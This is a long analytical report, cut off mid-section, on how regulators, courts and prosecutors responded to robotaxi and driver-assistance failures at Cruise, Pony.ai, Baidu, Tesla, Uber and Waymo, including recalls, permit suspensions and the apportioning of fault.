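Besides the fine, the consent order required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code, its important software updates, and the traffic violations it knew of, ticketed or not, for two years. The standing order requires neither mileage nor reports of violations without a crash, but NHTSA obtained both from this one company through the settlement. GM gave up on robotaxis less than three months after the settlement, which left little time to see how well the arrangement worked.

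In November 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco brought a criminal charge against Cruise for giving NHTSA a false record, and announced the outcome in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance program and report on it annually. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, and could revive it if Cruise broke the terms.

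This outcome is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's main finding in January, that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed the omissions on poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. But the offense Cruise admitted requires intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Prosecutors may have seen evidence that the law firm had not, or Cruise may have preferred an admission to a trial. Either way, the company's own report deserves less weight on the question of intent than it seemed to in January.

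### Was it the crash or the silence?

The three payments total $2,112,500, a trivial sum compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). The suspension and its aftermath hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). How much of this resulted from the crash, and how much from the way Cruise described it?

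The recall would almost certainly have happened anyway. NHTSA had the video on the first day, and the investigation it opened on October 16 was about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, not the company's candor. Cruise's own engineers found a real defect.

It is less clear whether Cruise's incomplete account of the crash led to the suspension. Legally, the finding that the cars were unsafe would have been enough, even if Cruise had disclosed everything. But the timing suggests that the incomplete account mattered. The DMV had the full video by October 13 but waited another 11 days to suspend the permits. On the evening of October 16, a Cruise employee told colleagues that a DMV official still spoke of closing out the crash before moving on to the company's plans for a larger fleet. If that message is accurate, the department had not yet decided on a suspension, even though it knew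 about the dragging. By October 23, the governor's office was telling a consultant to Cruise that DMV officials were furious and believed they had never seen the full video.

My reading of this evidence is uncertain because the DMV may have needed those 11 days to analyze the video and draft an order.

 Anger and caution would have produced much the same timetable.

The omission probably mattered most to Cruise's chances of coming back. The DMV depends largely on a company's own data, tests and explanations to judge whether a fix works. Once its officials believed that Cruise had misled them about the crash, they had little reason to trust what it said about the repair. Engineers can write new collision software in a few weeks and then test it, but the DMV can't test whether a company will volunteer bad news next time.

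The omission may also have put people at risk. Cars with the defective software stayed on California's roads for 22 days after the crash, and on roads elsewhere for 24. Cruise itself estimated a 1% to 10% chance of another such collision for every million miles driven. If the DMV had understood on October 3 what the city's officials understood that afternoon, it could have acted three weeks sooner.

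GM announced on December 10, 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and, as quoted by Reuters, an increasingly competitive market. GM was also cutting back its plans for electric cars, so it might have left the robotaxi business anyway. But Cruise had by then gone more than 13 months without driverless service while Waymo expanded, which must have made the remaining cost look worse.

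The closure also left NHTSA without a full answer on whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. Its staff reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case because Cruise had filed its recall and no longer had any cars on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), dated January 14.

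### Pony.ai, Baidu and Tesla

Pony.ai's case suggests that a company can lose its permit, and struggle to get it back, without hiding anything. On October 28, 2021, one of its driverless test cars hit a center divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California. No other vehicle was involved and nobody was hurt. The DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit that November but let it keep testing with safety drivers.

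Pony.ai traced the crash to a diagnostic check that had wrongly detected a mismatch in the car's location and shut the driving system down. After NHTSA pressed for a recall, the company filed one in March 2022 and corrected the software in all three affected cars. It was the first recall of an automated driving system. The repair did not restore Pony.ai's driverless permit, and in May 2022 the DMV also revoked its permit to test with safety drivers because the company had failed to monitor their driving records. Pony.ai later resumed supervised testing in California, but it built its driverless services in China and does not appear to have regained the driverless permit.

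Chinese authorities have used a broader suspension. On the evening of March 31, 2026, a system failure stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. In April, the press reported a national freeze on new driverless permits, which also kept Baidu's competitors from adding cars or entering new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan did not operate in the meantime. Public accounts do not make clear what Baidu had to prove before its cars could return to the city, or how fully they have returned. A freeze on the whole industry makes sense if other fleets could fail in the same way, but it also penalizes companies whose systems have worked.

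No suspension took effect in California's case against Tesla. Tesla needs no self-driving permit for its Level 2 software, so in July 2022 the DMV took action against the ordinary licenses that let it make and sell cars in the state, accusing the company of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding, put the manufacturing suspension on hold, and gave Tesla about two months to correct its marketing or have its sales license suspended for 30 days.

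Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving, and it now stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that the company had complied and would keep its licenses. The case had taken three and a half years, and the settlement did not require any change to how the cars drove. But the threat of suspension achieved what the DMV had asked for. Tesla knew exactly what to change, could change it at little cost, and stood to lose a month of sales in its largest American market if it refused. The DMV could also check Tesla's compliance by reading its advertisements, whereas readmitting Cruise or Pony.ai would have required the DMV to judge how a car would behave in the next unusual crash.

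## Why did California bar Waymo from freeways after a recall?

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on other roads. This was a narrower step than the DMV took in 2023, when it ordered all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road. It used a power to restrict permits that it had gained in April 2026. Waymo had already recalled its software in June for driving into freeway construction zones, and had installed the remedy on every affected car.

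### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). In the first construction-zone entries that Waymo has listed, its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19.

These closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have warned its cars before they reached a sign. On April 20 its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events and restricted freeway driving until the cars had "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". The recall report NHTSA published does not show how far these limits extended or when Waymo lifted them. On May 18 seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where crews were working,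 so the limits either never covered that area or had ended by then. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo gave two causes for the May entries: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, and it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Driving software generally compares several possible paths and penalizes each for such things as passing close to another vehicle. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is too low, the software can choose a path between the cones when, say, a merging truck makes the car's own lane look risky. Waymo did not identify the hazards or say how many of the seven cars each cause explained. Those numbers would be useful because the two causes need different repairs. Better cone recognition doesn't help a car that has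 already detected the cones and drives through anyway.

### The June recall

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. SFist (2026) reported that the halt covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and that riders could no longer take the freeway to San Francisco's airport that holiday weekend. Service on city streets continued, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

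Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars (Recall 26E035). NHTSA's acknowledgment, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates Waymo's report to June 12, within the legal deadline. As with the flood recall, Waymo filed before it had a final remedy and relied on limits in the meantime.

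This time the remedy came quickly, and Waymo began installing new software on June 16. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. It also improved how a car in that situation responds to emergency vehicles. Outside the driving software, Waymo changed how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Several of these measures would take effect only after a car had entered a construction zone or closure, so Waymo was evidently preparing for this to happen again.

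Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, four days before the last of its cars received the update. The recall report does not specify whether Waymo kept each car off freeways until it had the update. Freeway rides for the public did not resume until July 29, first in Phoenix and only for riders whom Waymo approved from an "interest list", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

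Waymo announced that it was returning to its entire freeway area, "including areas with construction", though it could have kept freeway rides away from roadworks for a few more months. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes the statement. Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval to return.

### How long did each repair hold?

By early November, Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. Counting the update of November 6, the company had tried three repairs in under seven months:

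| Entries | What Waymo did | Time until the next listed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Six in Phoenix, April 11 and 19 | Temporary freeway limits, then better information about closures | 29 days after the April 19 entries |
| Seven in the Bay Area, May 18 | Freeway halt, then the June recall remedy | At least 94 days after the update reached every car |
| Eight incidents, October 1 to November 6 | An update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" | Three days |

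The quoted purpose of the November update comes from the recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 9, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

The 94 days run from June 29 to October 1, the earliest possible date for any of the eight autumn incidents. Counted from July 29, when public freeway rides resumed, the quiet period was 64 days. It may have been shorter than either figure if October 1 is just the start of the period Waymo reviewed.

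Even the full 94 days without a recorded failure would be weak evidence that the fix had ever worked, because Waymo had offered public freeway rides with the unrepaired software for about five months before the first entry into a closure that it listed. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one included the winter and probably fewer freeway trips. A better test would compare how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered, before and after the update, but Waymo has not published those numbers.

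The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Because the cars run much the same software, if one enters a closed lane, others will probably do the same. Waymo could therefore limit repeats by keeping the whole fleet off that stretch of freeway as soon as the first car enters, but it has not disclosed whether it does so.

### The order of November 11

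The DMV based its order on two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The dates come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

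The first date is somewhat uncertain. On November 17, KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* placed both incidents in the previous week, which fits Waymo's three entries of November 9 better than November 5. There may have been two incidents with three cars each, or the press may have given different dates for the same one. If there were two, the department acted two days after the second.

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones with construction workers, vehicles and equipment in them. The department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents of May 18. A recall was not enough for California because the failure had recurred after the company's repair.

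The finding that the hazard was imminent is open to challenge, since it requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury and none of the autumn entries had hurt anyone. Potter reported that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But 11 entries without a collision are too few to show that the risk was low. Even if the entries were independent, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry. Road crews work on foot, often with only cones between them and the traffic. The DMV had waited for an injury with Cruise, and it had good reason not to do so again.

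The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. To have the restriction lifted, it must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has set no timetable.

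The order became public on November 17, six days after it took effect. That day Waymo announced that it had also halted driverless freeway trips outside California. It had been running such trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance", as quoted by Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It is unclear whether its cars in other states, which the order did not cover, kept using freeways during those six days.

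### Two more recalls

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls. One, 26E086, covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still developing the remedy, and the interim measure was again to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

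Accounts of the November recalls differ on how many cars they cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats a press figure of 3,871, whereas Rivers gives 4,488 for each. The lower number is from the June recall, which covered only cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. The November recalls cover both the fifth and sixth generations and appear to include the whole driverless fleet. The difference of 617 isn't the number of sixth-generation cars, because the June figure includes only systems produced up to May 19 and Waymo has probably added cars of both generations since.

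### Did the same fault come back?

Waymo has not published enough to show whether the autumn entries had the same cause as those in May. The part of the new filing that Wilkins quotes describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". That resembles the June description, but it doesn't mention the other cause given in June, which was giving too much weight to other hazards. Waymo may have fixed that problem and still have had trouble recognizing closures.

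A later software release may also have introduced a new fault, as happened with the school buses in 2025. Or the cars may have met closures laid out differently from those Waymo had used in testing. If sixth-generation cars were among those that entered the lanes, Waymo may not have designed the June remedy for their sensors, since that recall covered only the fifth generation. Waymo's decision to file a new recall instead of amending the old one does little to show which explanation is right, because the larger group of cars would have required a new filing anyway.

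Waymo's engineers could narrow down the cause by replaying the autumn incidents in simulation with the June software. If the June version also enters the closed lanes, the remedy never covered those situations. If it stays out, a later change is probably responsible. Replaying the May incidents with the November software would show whether the original repair still works.

The traffic break on Interstate 280 was probably a separate problem. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an open road, so that improvement may not have applied.

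### Was a partial restriction enough?

A partial restriction works best when a regulator can link the danger to an easily defined place or activity. Freeways suit this kind of restriction well because a ban on them is easy to check. The ban protected road crews as well as a full suspension would have, while passengers could still ride on city streets, where nobody had shown that this fault put people at risk.

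The restriction also lets Waymo prove that its repair works, because the company can still send cars onto California's freeways with a specialist ready to take over and count how often the cars handle a closure correctly.

Trips take longer under the restriction, and when Waymo left the freeways in the spring, some customers reported switching to services such as Uber, Gizmodo noted. Cars that would have used a freeway may also drive more miles on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Without figures for both kinds of road, it is impossible to tell how much risk the order moves from freeways to streets.

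A bigger weakness is that a partial restriction protects people only from dangers the regulator already knows about. The second recall of November 19 concerned intersections, which the freeway order does not cover. Cruise's full suspension, by contrast, happened to keep its cars off the road while they had an unrelated braking defect. The DMV could have suspended all the recalled Waymo cars, because an open federal recall of the driving system is itself a ground for doing so. But suspending a whole fleet in case it has other faults would be hard to justify as a general rule, because every fleet probably has some. A wider suspension makes more sense when a regulator no longer trusts what the company tells it, as happened with Cruise. The DMV's stated reasons for the Waymo order concern how the cars drove, and it has not publicly accused the company of hiding anything.

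The order improves on the June recall mainly because Waymo can no longer decide for itself when its driverless cars are ready to return to California's freeways. An earlier order might not have prevented the autumn entries. If the DMV had imposed the same condition in May, Waymo would have submitted its June software for review. That software went about three months without a listed failure, so the DMV might well have approved it if it had relied on a short trial and Waymo's simulations. To do better this time, the DMV would need results from many real closures, including some with unusual layouts, and would need to require new tests when Waymo changes the software again.

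Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a final remedy for the closed-lane recall. Neither the company nor the DMV appears to have announced a return to freeways by December 5.

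## How was fault established after crashes?

California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways without deciding who was to blame for any of the incidents behind the order. The DMV only had to judge what the cars should be allowed to do next. After a crash that injures or kills someone, victims, prosecutors and engineers want to know more than that, and no single American authority decides it for all of them. News reports often use the word "fault" for four separate findings:

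| Finding | Who decides | The question | Standard of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety defect | The maker or NHTSA, and a federal court if they disagree | Does the product pose an unreasonable risk? | More likely than not, if the case reaches court | Recall |
| Probable cause | The NTSB's board members | Why did this crash happen? | No formal standard | Recommendations |
| Civil liability | A jury or judge, unless the parties settle | Who owes the victims money, and how much? | More likely than not | Damages |
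| Criminal guilt | A jury or judge, unless the defendant pleads guilty | Did this person or company commit a particular crime? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, probation or a fine |

Federal agencies, civil litigants and prosecutors work from different evidence. NHTSA looks for a pattern across many crash reports and complaints. The NTSB reconstructs a single crash, usually with help from the company whose car was involved. In a civil case, each side can make the other hand over documents and data before trial. Prosecutors rely mostly on what the police collect.

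The NTSB's finding is not a legal verdict, though it is the easiest to mistake for one. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains on its opening pages that the agency's rules describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and that federal law bars its accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can generally use the investigators' separate factual reports, but not the board's conclusion about the cause.

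A recall can go ahead without settling who was to blame for a crash, because NHTSA has to judge the risk of future crashes. Suppose a driver using driver assistance looks at a phone and hits a stopped fire engine. A jury might put most of the blame on the driver. NHTSA could still find that the system makes it so easy to stop paying attention that such crashes will keep happening, and the driver's carelessness would be part of its evidence. NHTSA did not have to divide the blame between car and driver in each crash it had reviewed before Tesla recalled Autopilot's steering feature in 2023.

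### What Uber's software detected in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was alone in the car. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the system's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
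|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

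The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the radar tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software could not determine that she was walking across the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and predicted her path from how that type of object usually moves. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along the lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

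The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. The car gave Vasquez no warning when the pause began. When it ended, the software calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. Uber had programmed it to sound an alert and slow down gently in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterward.

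The pause was a poor design, but it probably mattered less than the earlier wrong predictions. Uber also limited how quickly the car's braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The software needed to predict her path earlier to avoid the collision. Uber changed it to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

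The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. Uber's engineers could have solved the incompatibility before the crash, since by the time Uber resumed testing that December, they had changed the radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority.

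### The driver and her employer

Vasquez looked down toward the center console 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final downward glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

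The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also cited as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

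Uber had made this more likely. In the fall of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. When it did, it found that 18 drivers had broken its phone rule in less than a year, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

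The board named two more contributing factors: Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan before testing a self-driving car with a person inside, and it still didn't when the board adopted its report 20 months after the crash. The board recommended that the state require an application and have experts review it.

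The board says it does not assign blame, but readers may take its listing of the driver under "probable cause" and the company under "contributing" as a ranking of blame. Such a ranking is hard to defend given the board's own finding that Vasquez's long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". A company that knows its drivers will tend to stop watching has at least as much power to prevent a crash as a driver who stops watching.

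### Suspension, settlement and a guilty plea

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. A week later, long before anyone had established the cause, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended its permission to test in the state. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Uber had already parked its cars, but the order meant it could no longer decide for itself when to return to Arizona. Uber closed its Tempe operation that May and resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

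Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no court decided whether the company was liable to them. NHTSA never declared a safety defect in the software. Uber had not sold the software to anyone and had already stopped using that version, so a recall would have added little.

The criminal case first went to a neighboring county because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a letter of March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case so that local prosecutors could consider other charges (Polk, 2019). Polk did not explain the decision, which came eight months before the NTSB published its criticism of Uber's safety culture. The NTSB report might not have changed her decision, because the standard for a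 criminal charge is much higher.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The defense argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving one person alone in the car. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez's lawyers also disputed what the phone evidence meant. They said the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while Vasquez looked at a work messaging program on another phone. On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) leaves the offense "undesignated", which means a judge can later classify it as a misdemeanor.

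In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Vasquez is the only person convicted over the crash, but no court ruled that Vasquez or anyone else had killed Herzberg.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the fault for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

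Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design and marketing had encouraged him to trust the system too much. McGee's carelessness was never in doubt, and much of the dispute was about what the car had detected and how it had responded. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students. Only the car's data, not a roadside witness, could show this.

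Tesla told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered it, and that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share of that was roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

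On July 9, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. That is a weak argument against punitive damages, which depend on how badly the company itself behaved. If Tesla oversold Autopilot, McGee's greater carelessness does not excuse the company.

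A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would give carmakers a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This concern is more serious because a jury sees one terrible crash in hindsight and hears much less about the drivers a different design might have helped or annoyed. NHTSA is better placed to weigh those effects across a fleet, but it cannot compensate anyone, and its recall of Autopilot came more than four years after this crash.

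The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit on punitive damages would be about $128 million, bringing total damages to about $170 million. A limit of three times the plaintiffs' full losses would be about $387 million, more than the jury awarded. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

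### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had climbed out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign, then run into the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo, going 17 mph in the opposite direction, braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries. These facts are preliminary and come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

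Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child. According to the company's model of human reactions, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). If both figures are right, the human's car would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

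But Waymo's comparison starts with a car already traveling at 17 mph past a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have been going more slowly. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph. The same braking would have stopped a car traveling at just under 16 mph in the same distance. This estimate is rough because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

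The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not published the Waymo's speed inside the school zone, so it is unclear whether the car exceeded 15 mph there or sped up only after leaving it.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation five days after the collision. The investigation covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and whether it obeyed speed limits, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). A car can react faster than any human and still not be cautious enough. Santa Monica police said the girl had entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings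 in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may affect civil liability, but it is a poor defense against a claim of too little caution, because drivers near a school should expect children to run into the road.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have decided whether there is a defect.

### Who gets the ticket?

When a person is supervising the system, police can ticket them like any other driver, and prosecutors can bring more serious charges. California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after their car, running on Autopilot, killed two people in a 2019 crash, NHPR reported.

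Who is held responsible when a car has no human driver depends on the state. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the driver under traffic law, and Arizona also lets police cite the company. In California, parking tickets could always go to a car's registered owner, but officers had no practical way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and could only report the violation to the company.

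Since July 1, 2026, a 2024 law has allowed California officers to issue a company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when its self-driving car appears to break traffic law. The notice carries no fine. Its main value is in alerting the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

A notice goes to the company, so the officer does not have to work out whether the software, the map or a remote worker made the mistake, which nobody could tell from the roadside. But a notice records only one officer's allegation, so the DMV would have to investigate the incident before treating it as evidence of an unreasonable risk. Most of the details it needs will be in the company's files.

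### How much depended on the company's evidence?

The account of what Uber's software detected in Tempe comes almost entirely from data that Uber supplied. The NTSB checked the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders and found that they agreed, but it had no independent way to check the software's changing classifications. There is little reason to suspect tampering, because the data were so damaging to Uber. But investigators cannot count on every company to be as forthcoming, and Cruise was not in 2023.

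The evidence against Vasquez was easier for outsiders to confirm. Police got the streaming records from the video companies. They also re-enacted the scene at night with an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. In Uber's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Polk concluded that the video probably did not accurately show what had happened, and asked for an expert to establish what the driver should have seen. On its own, the video made the crash look much harder to avoid than it was.

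This difference may help explain why the driver was the only one prosecuted. Police are used to proving that a driver was looking at a phone. To prove a crime by the company, prosecutors would have had to rely mostly on the company's own records to show what its managers knew about the risks and how they responded.

Civil courts have the strongest tools for obtaining such records, because a judge can punish a company that withholds them. But plaintiffs have to at least suspect that the data exist. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs needed an outside expert to find data that the company had told them were not there. A family that settles early, or can't afford such an expert, may never learn what the car recorded.

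In Santa Monica, a school surveillance camera also recorded the scene. Investigators may be able to use the footage to check the speeds Waymo reported, but not to learn what the software detected or why it drove at 17 mph. NHTSA can demand that information from Waymo as part of its defect investigation.

Investigators cannot obtain records that a company never made. Uber said that its managers spot-checked videos of its safety drivers, but the company kept a note only when a manager found a violation. The NTSB therefore could not establish how often managers had checked the videos.

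## Should a system be withdrawn if it is safer than human drivers on average?

Juries, prosecutors and NHTSA can reach a finding about a crash without considering how many other crashes the same system has prevented. People who oppose suspensions think regulators should consider this. If robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than the drivers who would replace them, suspending them sends passengers back to more dangerous cars and increases total injuries. Waymo estimated in March 2026 that its cars, then driving over four million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, suspending the whole fleet for three months would have led to about 11 extra serious-injury crashes, whereas Waymo's school-bus fault caused no collisions.

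Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, takes a similar view and warned in Smart Cities Dive against "overreactions caused by a single viral video". The argument is serious, but it depends on how much safer the cars are and on who would drive instead.

### How much safer are Waymo's cars?

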